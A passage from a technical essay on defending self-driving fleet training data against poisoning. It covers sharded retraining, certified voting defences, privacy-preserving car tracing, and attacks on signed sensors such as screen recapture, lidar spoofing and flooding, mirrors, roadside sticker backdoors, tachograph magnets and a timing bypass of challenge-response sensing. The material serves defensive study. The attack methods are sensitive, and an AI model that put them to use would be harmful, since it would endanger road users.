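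The operator then has to train a replacement without those clips. Training the old model further on clean data takes less compute, but the backdoor may survive. The approximate forgetting in Shan and colleagues' method is good enough for comparing clusters, but the backdoor may also survive if it is used to repair the model.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduce the retraining needed for full removal with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It divides the data into separate groups, or shards, and trains one model on each. The models share nothing during training, and their predictions are combined by vote. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. *Machine Unlearning* addresses requests from people who want their data deleted and does not study poisoning. Its standard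 is stricter than poisoning requires, because the resulting model has to be one that training without the deleted data could have produced.

Suppose the operator divides the 10,000 cars at random into 50 groups of 200 and trains a separate model on each group. With eight clips per car, each group has 1,600 clips. Removing car 4,217 means retraining one model on 1,592 clips, about 2% of the work of retraining on everything. To keep the work this low, all the clips from one car have to go into the same group. If the operator assigned clips individually, the car's eight clips would be spread across about 7.5 groups on average, and removing them would take about 15% of the work of a full retraining.

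For K bad cars removed together, a formula by Bourtoule and colleagues, adapted to eight clips per car, gives the expected number of clips to train on again:

80,000 × (1 − (1 − 1/50)ᴷ) − 8K

| Bad cars | Groups to retrain, on average | Clips to train on again | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,592 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 14,600 | 18% |
| 25 | 20 | 31,500 | 40% |
| 150 | 48 | 74,900 | 95% |

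The last row agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the savings disappear at about three removals per shard. An operator that expects problems from a particular workshop can put that workshop's cars in the same group to reduce the number of models it has to retrain.

The operator can also add each group's data in stages and save the model before each new stage. Retraining can then start from the model saved just before the bad car's clips were added. With R stages, this takes on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the compute needed to retrain the group's model from the beginning, or 70% with ten stages.

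Separate groups also make tracing easier. The engineers can test all 50 models on the sign with the yellow square and see which ones classify it as a speed limit. The groups used to train those models may contain poisoned clips, and the test needs no retraining.

Grouping by car doesn't help when the source of the fault isn't a car. If version 7 of the labelling model mislabelled clips from every car, all 50 groups need retraining. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) deals with a related problem, removing an entire class of images, by arranging the data so that fewer parts of the model need retraining.

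### How many corrupted groups a vote can survive

The 50 models also limit how much any one source can influence a decision. Suppose 38 of them classify a sign as "stop sign" and 12 as "speed limit". An attacker who controls a group's data can at most switch that group's vote, which takes one vote from "stop sign" and gives it to "speed limit". The gap of 26 shrinks by two. With c corrupted groups, "stop sign" still wins if

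38 − c > 12 + c, so c < 13

After 12 corrupted groups the vote is 26 to 24, and a thirteenth ties it at 25 to 25. By the same argument, an operator who sees a vote of 38 to 12 and is confident that attackers reached no more than 12 groups can conclude that clean data would have produced the same winner.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses such votes to guarantee predictions against poisoning. It assigns each training example to a group by its hash, so adding or deleting one example changes only one model. A fleet operator could hash the car's identity instead, so that the guarantee counts cars rather than clips. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the method settles ties in favour of the class listed first. If that class is "stop sign", the result still holds when a thirteenth group is corrupted.

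In the worst case, 13 cars (0.13% of the fleet) in 13 different groups could overturn the vote. With random assignment, an attacker would need about 15 cars on average to reach 13 groups. The bound is cautious because it assumes that one bad car can completely control its group's model, and eight clips out of 1,600 might not be enough for that.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, if the trigger works only after someone has poisoned the training data. However, the groups have to be independent, because a dishonest labeller who works on clips from every group could corrupt all 50 models, and so could a poisoned model that all 50 started from.

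The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The harder task presumably needs more data per model, which leaves fewer models to vote.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured how much accuracy this kind of sharding loses. On two simple tasks, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points with 20 shards, but by more than five points with more than 20. On ImageNet, the right answer was among the model's five best guesses 92.9% of the time with ordinary training, and about 16 points less often with shards. Averaging the models' confidence instead of counting votes reduced the gap to about 12 points. In a test on another dataset with ten shards, starting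 from a pretrained model reduced the gap to less than one point, but the pretrained model has to be trained on data the operator trusts.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern. Much larger gains may be impossible, because both voting methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture* is correct and the models learn from as little data as possible.

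A driving model produces more than class labels. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace the majority vote for tasks whose output is not a class label. Averaging the models' outputs would be dangerous for steering, because if half the models pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. Running 50 models in every car would also take about 50 times the computation of one model of the same size. The vote is more practical on the operator's servers, for example to check the labels on signs before training a single driving model.

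### Tracing cars without exposing their drivers

To remove a car's data or keep all of it in one group, the operator has to know which clips came from the same car. Drivers have good reason to object, because a month of clips with times and positions can show where they live, work and see a doctor, even without a name in the file. Making every clip anonymous would protect drivers but break the voting guarantee, because one car could submit clips under 50 unrelated identities and reach all 50 groups.

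Engineers faced a similar conflict with vehicle-to-vehicle messages, in which cars broadcast their position and speed about ten times a second to help others avoid collisions. The messages need signatures, since otherwise anyone could fake messages from a braking car that doesn't exist. But if a car always used the same certificate, someone with enough roadside receivers could track it around a city.

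The US Security Credential Management System gives each car a set of pseudonym certificates, typically 20 a week, that contain no name or vehicle number. The car switches between them. A receiver can confirm that a message came from an enrolled car but can't use the certificates to tell whether two messages signed with different certificates came from the same car.

Each certificate also contains a linkage value, which makes it possible to connect a car's certificates if the car misbehaves. Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, each hold a secret seed for the car and replace it every week with its hash. In simplified form, certificate j in week i contains

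v(i, j) = E_a(j) ⊕ E_b(j), with aᵢ₊₁ = H(aᵢ) and bᵢ₊₁ = H(bᵢ)

where a and b are the two seeds for week i and E is encryption with the seed as the key. Neither authority can calculate v alone. If an investigation finds that a car sent false messages, both authorities release the current seeds. Receivers can then calculate the linkage values for that week and all later weeks and reject the car's messages. Nobody can work backwards from these seeds, so the car's earlier journeys stay private.

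An operator removing poisoned clips, by contrast, needs to find clips that are already in the dataset. The authorities would have to use the seeds from the first suspect week, and anyone who received those seeds could link everything the car had uploaded since. It would be safer for the authorities to do the matching themselves, using only the linkage values of the stored clips, and return a list of clips to withdraw. The operator would learn that those clips came from the same car but nothing new about other cars.

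Some protections don't require linking. Each certificate could include the number of the car's training group, which 200 cars share. The operator could then keep each car in a single group and drop a suspicious group without identifying the car responsible. To limit a car to two clips of a rare scene, the operator could issue it two single-use upload certificates for that collection. Smaller groups would make tracing more precise but reduce privacy, especially if only one car in a group is based in a particular town.

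The messaging system deliberately divides the power to link a car's certificates. One organisation knows which car requested certificates, another issues them without knowing who receives them, and two linkage authorities hold the seeds. If a carmaker ran all four functions, a manager or other well-placed insider could have any driver's clips linked. At least one linkage authority should be independent of the carmaker, such as a vehicle inspection body, and should ask for evidence before it helps. A score from a tracing method shouldn't be enough on its own, because it could implicate an innocent driver.

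Even a well-designed certificate system can't hide what is in the video. A clip that starts in a driveway may identify the household, and the car's mobile connection may identify its owner. The operator would also have to cut the beginning and end of each trip and delete the network details after the upload.

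## Staged scenes, screens and spoofed sensors

The protections described so far apply to data that a sensor has already produced. An attacker can change what the sensor measures, or arrange the scene in front of it, without invalidating any signature or log entry.

### What a valid signature supports

If the camera's signature on the stop-sign clip is valid, someone with that camera's private key signed exactly these bits. If the hardware has also kept the key secret and signs only its own measurements, then this camera measured them. Trusted time tokens can narrow down when this happened.

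To conclude that the clip shows ordinary traffic, the engineer needs four more premises:

- The light that reached the camera came from the road scene, and not from a screen or an attacker's laser.
- Nobody arranged the scene to influence the recording.
- The driver and everyone else in the clip behaved as they normally would.
- The clip is a fair sample of such scenes.

Cryptography can't establish the first three premises, because it detects changes to data and these premises concern events that took place before there was any data to sign. Similarly, a signature on a witness statement shows who made it, but the statement can still be false. Tamper-evident logs help a little with the fourth premise because they can show that a car held back footage, but the owner still chooses where to drive.

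### The same signature in probabilities

Take a dataset of 1,000,000 clips, of which 100 are injected and 10 are staged. A digital injection feeds false data into the system behind the sensor, so no sensor ever measured them. A staged scene is a real scene that someone arranged to mislead the model. The numbers are illustrative, as are the chances of a valid signature:

| Kind of clip | Number | Chance of a valid signature | Expected number that pass |
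|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Staged | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Honest | 999,890 | 99% | 989,891 |

The 1% for injected clips allows for attackers who have stolen a key. The 99% for the others allows for faults such as a damaged file or an expired certificate. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of a valid signature V:

odds after the check = odds before × P(V | attack) / P(V | honest)

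For injection, the ratio is 0.01/0.99, or 1 to 99, so passing the check lowers the chance that a clip is injected from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 990,000. For staging, the ratio is 0.99/0.99, or 1, so the odds that a clip is staged rather than honest don't change. The share of staged clips among those that pass rises slightly, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 99,990, because the check has removed most of the injected ones. Before the check, a bad clip was ten times as likely to be injected as staged, but a bad clip that passes is about ten times as likely to be staged as injected.

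The strength of the evidence against injection depends on the hardware. If half of the injected clips came from attackers with stolen keys, 50 of them would pass, and a valid signature would only about halve the odds of injection. Better hardware doesn't change the ratio for staging. An attacker who stages a scene may even make sure that the camera's signing works, which would push the ratio slightly above 1.

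About 10,100 clips fail the check in this example, and only 99 of those are injected. A missing signature is therefore a reason to inspect a clip more closely, but most unsigned clips are honest. The same applies to Apple Reference Image, the iPhone mode in which the sensor signs its own pixels. Khaleej Times' *Can Apple’s new iPhone feature detect celebrity deepfakes?* (2026) points out that a photograph without a reference image may come from another device or have lost its metadata. According to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026), the feature was not due to be available in China at launch, and iPhone 18 Pro models in the EU would be unable to capture reference images. Honest photographers there would have no signature. A mixed fleet has the same problem if its older cars lack signing cameras.

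### Injection and presentation attacks

Companies that verify faces, for example when someone opens a bank account on a phone, divide attacks into two kinds. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false picture to the software. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a mask or a photograph.

The first kind includes the HDMI adapter in the camera link and the yellow square that an attacker pastes into stored frames. A signature made inside the sensor defends well against both, while one made in the vehicle's computer protects against injection only to the extent that the computer checked the link.

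Recapture is a presentation attack in which someone points a genuine camera at a screen or a print. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it on cameras that record provenance. They photographed a scene, removed a wallet from the picture with editing software, displayed the result on a television and photographed the screen. The second photograph has a valid signature because a genuine camera took it and nobody has edited it since.

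They also tested whether people can tell recaptures from original photographs. Each of 43 participants sorted eight originals and eight recaptures from large, high-quality televisions into the two groups. The participants knew that some of the pictures were recaptures, but they were right 50.15% of the time, about the same as guessing. Their average age was 24 and most were students at the researchers' university, so poor eyesight or unfamiliarity with screens is an unlikely explanation. A labeller who isn't expecting a recapture would probably do no better.

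Face recognition systems faced this problem earlier. Liu and colleagues recount that attackers fooled the first systems with printed photographs, then switched to screens once these could match the quality of a print and also play video. Developers responded with depth sensors and liveness tests, which check that a living person is in front of the camera. These defences benefit from a predictable subject, because every face is solid and a customer can turn their head when prompted. Fleet operators lack these advantages, because road junctions have no standard shape and can't respond to a prompt.

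An owner could do this with a car by parking it in a garage, putting its driven wheels on rollers and showing a film on a large screen in front of the windscreen. The camera would sign the frames, and the signed speed would match the film because the wheels were turning. The record would prove that this camera received this light during a certain period while the wheels were turning. The car's other sensors would be harder to spoof, since a lidar would measure the distance to a flat screen. *Scoop* compares depth and picture in a similar way on phones. *Breaking infrared recapture detection* (2026) describes how to defeat one such check, which relies on a second, infrared camera.

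Recapture can also affect only part of the picture, as when a real person stands in front of a screen. On the road, a camera might record a life-size photograph of a pedestrian in an advertisement on the back of a bus. Liu and colleagues call a recapture misleading if a viewer can't tell that there is a screen or print, and malicious only if someone also made the content to deceive. The advertisement might be misleading without being malicious, and an engineer may well want it in the dataset so that the next model doesn't brake for it.

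### The debate over Apple's camera mode

When Apple published its design in September 2026, critics almost immediately raised the problem of recapture, in which a camera photographs a screen instead of a real scene. InfoQ reports that developers also doubted whether the feature suits identity verification. That doubt follows from the recapture problem, because showing a camera someone else's face is an established way to cheat an identity check.

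Apple introduces the problem as one of proving that something actually happened. A sharp photograph of a television can't prove that the events on the screen happened, but everything Apple claims about it would still be true. It is "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera", and it has "semantic authenticity", by which Apple means that the finished picture faithfully shows what the sensor captured.

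*Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) is more favourable. Sam Gregory worked on trustworthy capture tools with the human rights organisation WITNESS for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He calls Apple's approach to capture the most reliable so far for ensuring that a photo shows reality. He describes it more exactly as defending the photons that crossed the sensor, which is a narrower achievement. He notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for pictures of screens, which specialist capture apps have done for some time.

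Apple keeps the details of that analysis private, so it may include an unannounced check for screens. The part Apple has described checks for the characteristics of Apple's own sensors, which wouldn't be enough to detect a recaptured picture, because an Apple sensor took that picture too.

The critics are right about this limit, but the feature is still useful to a newspaper that receives a photograph from a reporter it trusts. The newspaper already has reason to believe the reporter did not photograph a television, and the signature adds evidence that nobody altered the picture afterwards. A fleet operator with 10,000 car owners it does not know has no such reason to trust that their sensors recorded real scenes.

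### Laser pulses and mirrors

Sensor spoofing means sending light, laser pulses or other signals at a genuine sensor so that it measures something that isn't there. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that this is hard for the sensor to notice because the attacker uses the same physical channel as the sensor and doesn't touch the processing or transmission of the data. A lidar that signs its point cloud will therefore sign the false points too.

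In the simplest version, the attacker waits for the lidar's pulse and sends one back after a delay τ. If the attacker's device is L metres away, the lidar calculates a distance of

d = L + cτ/2

where c is the speed of light. From 20 metres away, a delay of 100 nanoseconds creates a point at 35 metres. This method can't create a point closer than the device. To make a point appear at 10 metres, the device would have to fire at the same instant as the lidar, before the lidar's pulse had reached it. The attacker has to predict the pulse, which is possible if the lidar fires on a fixed schedule.

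Attackers can add false points to the output of older lidars. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports stable spoofing of at most 200 points on the Velodyne VLP-16, a first-generation model. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, and some also fingerprint them, typically by sending pairs of pulses with a varying gap, so that they can recognise their own echoes. Attackers then turned to removing objects by flooding the receiver with pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar's own. This hides the real echoes among false ones, and the attacker doesn't need to predict the lidar's timing. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *WIP*, used this method to remove more than 72% of the points in an area of 10 by 10 metres and make real vehicles disappear from the lidar's view.

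Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* describes a larger study from 2024, in which Takami Sato and colleagues tested nine commercial lidars and found weaknesses in both older and newer models. The weaknesses differ by generation:

| Attack | First-generation lidar (VLP-16) | Newer lidars |
|---|---|---|
| Adding points in a chosen pattern | 200 points in 2020; more than 6,000, across more than 80 degrees, in 2024 | Not possible in the 2024 tests; random timing and fingerprinting both hinder it |
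| Removing real points | Possible with several methods | Possible by flooding; fingerprinting weakened this in 2024, but a later adaptive version removed more than 96% of points within the attacked angle |

The adaptive version requires some knowledge of the particular lidar. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which proposes a new lidar chip, also treats timing-only fingerprints as insufficient, because any light that arrives while the receiver is active looks like an echo.

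A valid lidar record proves that the unit received light at certain times and calculated the recorded points from it, but not that the light came from the unit's own laser. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* reports that false points are statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones in the point cloud, so an engineer can't pick them out later from that data alone.

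Lasers can also falsify the position a car attaches to its clips. Some self-driving cars find their position by matching lidar points against a map. In real-world tests with ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three popular matching methods it attacked. This is more than a typical lane width, so a car could sign a record that places it in the wrong lane.

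These researchers wanted to mislead a moving car rather than a model later trained on its recordings. Spoofing has practical drawbacks as a way to poison a dataset. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that it requires precise aiming, tight synchronisation with the lidar's scan and continuous contact, all of which are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle. The paper's own attack puts malware inside the lidar and activates it from a distance with a modulated signal. This undermines the assumption that the hardware is sound. If the malware runs before the unit signs its points, the signature will cover the malware's output.

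Mirrors need no aiming once they are in place. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses flat mirrors to add false objects to a lidar's view or hide real ones. If a mirror 12 metres ahead deflects the beam to a wall 8 metres to the side, the echo returns the same way and the lidar records a point 20 metres straight ahead. In simulator tests with the driving software Autoware, the mirrors led to missed objects and hazardous driving. Even the stronger claim, that the light came from the lidar's own laser, would be true here. The recorded position is wrong because it is calculated as if the light had travelled to the object and back in a straight line.

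### Scenes that really happened

If someone covers a 30 km/h sign with one that reads 80, the car's sensors still measure the scene correctly. A valid record proves that a sign reading 80 stood in front of the car, and an honest labeller will write "80". That label describes the picture correctly but gives the wrong legal limit for that road. Legitimate temporary signs at roadworks produce the same kind of record, so the engineer needs a source outside the clip, such as the road authority, to tell the two apart.

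Actors can mislead the model without altering any object. Two people could stand at the kerb of a junction and wave on every car that arrives. The drivers carry on, and the camera, lidar and radar data are consistent. The clips misrepresent only how often pedestrians let cars go first. If people step into the road in 20 of 100 unstaged clips of someone hesitating at a kerb, adding 100 staged clips in which nobody steps out lowers the rate in the dataset from 20% to 10%. A model trained on those clips may predict that pedestrians will wait more often than they do.

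Staging a scene can be legitimate. Carmakers arrange emergency stops with dummies on test tracks because they can't wait for enough real emergencies. An engineer needs to know who arranged a scene and why. An operator can record this in the manifest for its own test drives, but an attacker will leave it out.

The hardest case is a genuine steering correction made in bad faith. Suppose the driver supervises the car's software and takes over when it makes a mistake, and the operator trains the next model on these corrections. A driver who wants that model to pass cyclists too closely could take over at every cyclist and steer a little nearer. The record can prove that the steering wheel turned four degrees at a certain moment. If the car also measures the force on the wheel, the record can support the conclusion that a person, not the car's motor, turned it.

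No sensor measures the driver's motive. A malicious driver can produce the same record as one who is avoiding a pothole or driving badly. Comparing sensors doesn't help, because they all record the same real movement. The operator can only judge the action, for example by rejecting corrections that leave a cyclist less than a set distance. This would exclude the most dangerous examples, whatever the motive, but an attacker could still leave just enough room for a correction to be accepted.

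### Treaty sensors and tachographs

Arms control faced a similar problem during the Cold War. To monitor a treaty, such as a limit on underground nuclear tests, a country needed sensors on the territory of the country it suspected. The monitor feared that the host would forge the readings. The host feared that the sensors would send home more than the treaty allowed, so it wanted to read every message.

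Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories summarised nearly two decades of work on authenticating treaty-monitoring data in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). His solution links two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. The data need not be secret, and a message can't be forged undetected unless all the parties collude. An outside arbiter can also check the data. A fleet could borrow the idea by requiring the carmaker, the camera supplier and a vehicle inspection body each to sign the data with its own equipment.

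Simmons limits his solution at the start by assuming that a suitable sensor system already exists and that the host can deceive the monitor only by manipulating the data, through forgery, modification or retransmission. A host could instead test a bomb inside a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves that reach the sensor. All the parties' equipment would correctly authenticate the readings.

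Lorry drivers in Europe used a much cheaper method to falsify records from digital tachographs, which log driving and rest times so that the authorities can check whether drivers take their breaks. A motion sensor on the gearbox sends data to a recording unit in the cab, and secret keys protect the connection. The driver has physical access to the equipment and may gain from a false record, much like a car owner with a reason to poison a fleet log.

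Some drivers put a magnet on the tachograph's sensor. Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, reported that magistrates in Rochdale fined a driver £200 for this in October 2009. His tachograph had shown him at rest while he was driving. He did not need a key, because the magnet disturbed the sensor's measurement and the equipment then protected the false reading like any other.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) responded with physical measures. From October 2012, the sensor had to resist magnetic fields or trigger a fault record when one disturbed it. The tachograph also had to check the sensor against at least one independent source of motion data. If the sensor reported zero speed while another source reported movement for more than one continuous minute, the tachograph had to record a "Vehicle Motion Conflict". The preamble also called for workshops to check for manipulation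 devices and broken seals during inspections. In June 2010, Commercial Motor quoted an industry representative who expected the second source of speed data to improve matters.

Later EU rules specify a satellite receiver as the second source. A driver can jam or imitate satellite signals too, but then has to make the two false readings agree. The tachograph rule's one-minute threshold would be too long for fleet logs, because an attacker who needs only a 20-second clip could disturb a sensor for a full minute before the rule required a record.

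### Hundreds of honest cars at one junction

Signatures are still worth using. Without them, someone with access to the upload server could generate a thousand false clips overnight from another country. If clips must be signed, the attacker has to steal keys or work in the physical world. Liu and colleagues note that software can produce digital fakes in large quantities, whereas their recapture attack requires someone to set up each scene, although a television and a phone mount are enough. Signatures also tie each clip to a device and, with trustworthy sources, to a time and a place, which gives the operator something to investigate and a way to find related clips.

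Limiting each car to two clips helps most against attackers who use their own cars, because they must then obtain many of them. An attacker who leaves the recording to other people can avoid obtaining many cars.

An attacker could stick a yellow square on a stop sign at a quiet junction with a clear view, where most drivers slow down but don't quite stop. Over the following weeks, 300 cars from the fleet might pass and each upload one clip of the car rolling past the marked sign. The owners are honest, and their cameras, computers and logs all work correctly. A model trained to copy the fleet's drivers may still learn that it doesn't have to stop at signs with yellow squares.

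Like the attack with a single staged clip, this one might fail, for instance if the operator filters out bad driving before training. It could still work even though the 300 clips would make up only about 0.4% of a dataset of 80,000, because they could be the only ones with a yellow square on a stop sign. In that case, nothing in the data, including the thousands of ordinary stops, would contradict the pattern.

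Tracing the clips to devices helps little here because it leads to 300 innocent owners. Revoking their keys would remove uncompromised cars from the fleet and leave the sticker on the sign. The limit of two clips per car has no effect because each car sent only one. Training 50 models on separate groups of cars and combining their votes doesn't guarantee a safe result. The chance that a particular group contains none of the 300 cars is (49/50)³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so clips of the sticker will almost certainly reach nearly every group, far more than the guarantee allows. Each group would receive about six of these clips among 1,600, which may or may not be enough to change its model.

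Having to be there in person also deters attackers less than one might expect. The attacker has to visit the junction only once, for a minute or two, and doesn't need a car from the fleet. A passing car might record them, but this is unlikely at a quiet junction at night.

The time and place are more useful. All 300 records come from the same junction, and earlier clips from there show the sign without a sticker, so the operator can work out roughly when the sticker appeared. After a failure, engineers can group clips by location, as they would by workshop or labeller, and remove the whole group. This only works if the operator keeps the location. An operator that normally deletes precise positions to protect drivers could keep a code for the junction that isn't linked to the car.

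The operator could also limit how many clips it accepts from each place. With a limit of five per junction, an attacker who wanted 300 clips in the dataset would have to put stickers on signs at 60 junctions. That is still possible, but each visit would give passing cars another chance to record the person placing the stickers.

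## Physical checks and comparison between vehicles

A camera's signature is valid whether the camera filmed a real junction or a television showing one. To tell the two apart, the operator has to test what the sensor measured, for example by looking for traces of a screen or checking whether the accelerometer recorded the braking that the video shows. These tests are statistical and will flag some honest clips and miss some attackers, so their error rates matter as much as how they work.

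### Traces of a screen

A recapture detector estimates whether a picture shows a real scene or a screen. It uses traits of the display, unlike Apple's confidence score, which uses traits of the sensor.

The best-known trace is moiré, the wavy bands that appear when two fine grids overlap, such as the dots of a screen and the pixels of a camera sensor. If the dots fall 1.05 pixels apart on the sensor, the two grids drift in and out of step every 21 pixels, and the picture shows faint bands at that spacing. *Learning Feature Disentanglement and Dynamic Fusion for Recaptured Image Forensic* (2022) describes a detector that filters out the fine detail to find moiré, and looks separately for the edges of the device, reflections and other signs such as a mouse pointer. *Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer* (2024) adds blur and lens distortion.

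*Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) tested a detector on 225 original photographs and 225 recaptures, taken with several phones and displays. The detector wrongly flagged 1.78% of the originals and missed 0.89% of the recaptures (about two pictures). The misses came from high-quality OLED screens photographed almost head-on, in surroundings about as bright as the display. An attacker can arrange these conditions, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to how often a careful attacker would succeed.

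False alarms are also a problem for a fleet. If a detector flagged 1.78% of 80,000 honest clips, someone would have to review about 1,420 of them. Rejecting a clip after an alarm on any single frame would be much worse. A 20-second clip has 600 frames, so nearly every clip would fail if the errors were independent. The operator would instead have to combine the scores of many frames. It would also have to remeasure the error rates on its own cars, because the test used phones held 20 to 50 centimetres from a display, and a windscreen adds reflections.

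Moiré is easy to weaken. According to *Moiré Zero* (2025), display factories suppress it by defocusing their inspection cameras, which also makes the images less sharp. An attacker could get the same effect by placing a screen where the car's camera is slightly out of focus. *Moiré Zero* also presents a neural network that removes moiré from a captured image, but running it after the sensor has signed the image would invalidate the signature.

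Filming a screen can also hide computer-generated footage from detection software. *Through the Lens* (2025) tested deepfake detectors on videos filmed from screens, and the best one averaged an AUC of 84.5%. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video, so guessing would score 50%.

### A flat world in front of the camera

A screen also has the wrong depth. Two cameras side by side see an object at slightly different positions in their pictures, and the shift, in pixels, is

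δ = fB / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and Z is the distance to the object. With f = 2,000 and cameras 20 centimetres apart, a stop sign 30 metres away shifts by 13 pixels and a parked car at 10 metres by 40. If both are pictures on a screen 3 metres away, both shift by 133 pixels.

If the screen is tilted, the shift varies across the picture, but because the screen is flat it varies linearly: δ = au + bv + c, where u and v are the pixel's coordinates. The check finds the best-fitting a, b and c and measures how far the real shifts depart from that fit, which is much further for a road scene than for a screen. The back of a lorry that fills the view at a red light will also look flat, so the operator should test the whole clip rather than a single moment.

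A stereo depth check needs two views captured at the same time. Software can estimate depth from a single moving camera, but a film of a real drive contains the same changes in perspective as the drive, so the film would pass this check. If the car has only one forward camera, a lidar can supply the second measurement. An attacker can pass the stereo check by placing a separate small display in front of each lens, and can pass any depth check by building the scene from solid objects.

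### Agreement between sensors

Other sensors make the garage film harder to pass off as a drive. Suppose the film shows the car braking from 50 km/h to a stop in four seconds, while its wheels slow down on rollers. A real car would decelerate at about 3.5 m/s², and its accelerometer would measure that. On the rollers it measures almost nothing. In simplified form, the check is

|Δv_wheels − ∫a dt| ≤ limit

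where a is the measured acceleration along the road and Δv_wheels is the change in speed according to the wheels. The attacker could tilt the car forwards so that gravity imitates the braking, as flight simulators do, but this would take a tilt of about 21 degrees, and a gyroscope would measure the rotation.

Cars with untampered data can fail this check on hills. A 5% slope adds about 0.5 m/s² to the measured acceleration, which becomes a speed error of nearly 10 m/s over 20 seconds unless the software corrects for it. The limit therefore has to allow for some error, and a patient attacker can stay within it.

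Camera and lidar can check each other too. Software projects the lidar points into the camera image and looks for objects that only one sensor detected. If an attacker has used a laser to erase a pedestrian from the point cloud, the pedestrian still appears in the camera image.

Researchers disagree about how much such agreement protects a car. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed lasers from up to 110 metres away at a car driving at up to 60 km/h. The flooding attack removed objects at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. They consider comparison between different kinds of sensor helpful but far from sufficient, because self-driving cars rely heavily on lidar and researchers have also found ways to attack cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors. In a separate test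 at 5 km/h, a self-driving vehicle hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. The vehicle used only lidar to detect objects, so the crash is stronger evidence against depending on one sensor than against comparing several.

Conflicts between sensors are also easier to handle in a training log than on the road. A moving car has a fraction of a second to determine which sensor to rely on, while the operator can compare the sensor records later and discard any clip where they conflict.

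The flooding attack may even be detectable from the lidar data alone. Sato and colleagues expect that a measure of randomness would detect its scattered points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* seems to contradict this, since it calls false points statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The explanation is probably that a single false point looks normal, but thousands of them destroy the smooth surfaces of cars and walls. A carefully placed pattern on an older lidar would leave no such disorder. The alarm level is also hard to set. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which attacks positioning by lidar, includes a detector that suppressed sudden jumps in position, but its best settings were hard to find on an unfamiliar course.

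These checks assume that the records come from separate sensors. An owner who controls the vehicle's computer could fabricate camera, lidar and acceleration records that agree perfectly. The operator can therefore count that agreement as evidence only if each sensor, or trusted hardware beside it, authenticates the sensor's data.

### Switching the sensor off at random

Active sensors, such as lidar and radar, emit a signal and measure what returns. This allows a test that a camera can't use. In 2015 Yasser Shoukry and colleagues proposed PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication, in which the sensor stops emitting at moments that an attacker can't predict. In simplified form, the receiver measures

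y(t) = u(t)·s(t) + a(t) + noise

Here s is the true echo, a is the attacker's signal, and u is 1 when the emitter is on and 0 when it is off. The test has four steps:

1. The sensor works normally, with u = 1.
2. At a random moment it switches its emitter off but leaves the receiver on.
3. It measures the signal that still arrives. Without an attacker, this should be only noise.
4. If the signal is stronger than the noise allows, the sensor reports an attack.

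A real emitter's signal takes a moment to fade, so a second version compares the received signal with a model of the expected fading. The extended paper, *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), applies the idea to magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and to detecting eavesdropping on RFID tags. It concludes that the method detects attacks accurately and reliably.

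The reply came quickly. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, built PyCRA's test into a medical drop counter, which uses infrared light to count the drops in an infusion, and bypassed it completely. The sensor doesn't observe the signal continuously. At the 200 kHz used in the original work, it takes a reading every 5 microseconds. If the emitter switches off just after one reading, an attacker who notices and stops within 5 microseconds leaves nothing for the next reading to find:

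t_attacker < T_sample

KAIST's *Sampling Race*, a summary from the institute where Shin and colleagues worked, gives the attacker's delay as 2.8 microseconds, using a hobbyist Arduino board and a few cheap components. The attacker can start to react while the emitter is still fading. Reading the sensor more than about 357,000 times a second would defeat this attacker, but not one with a faster circuit. The second version of the test fails in the same way if the attacker is fast enough. The summary recommends shielding the sensor and adding other kinds of sensors. Shielding may be possible for a drop counter, but a lidar needs a clear view of the road.

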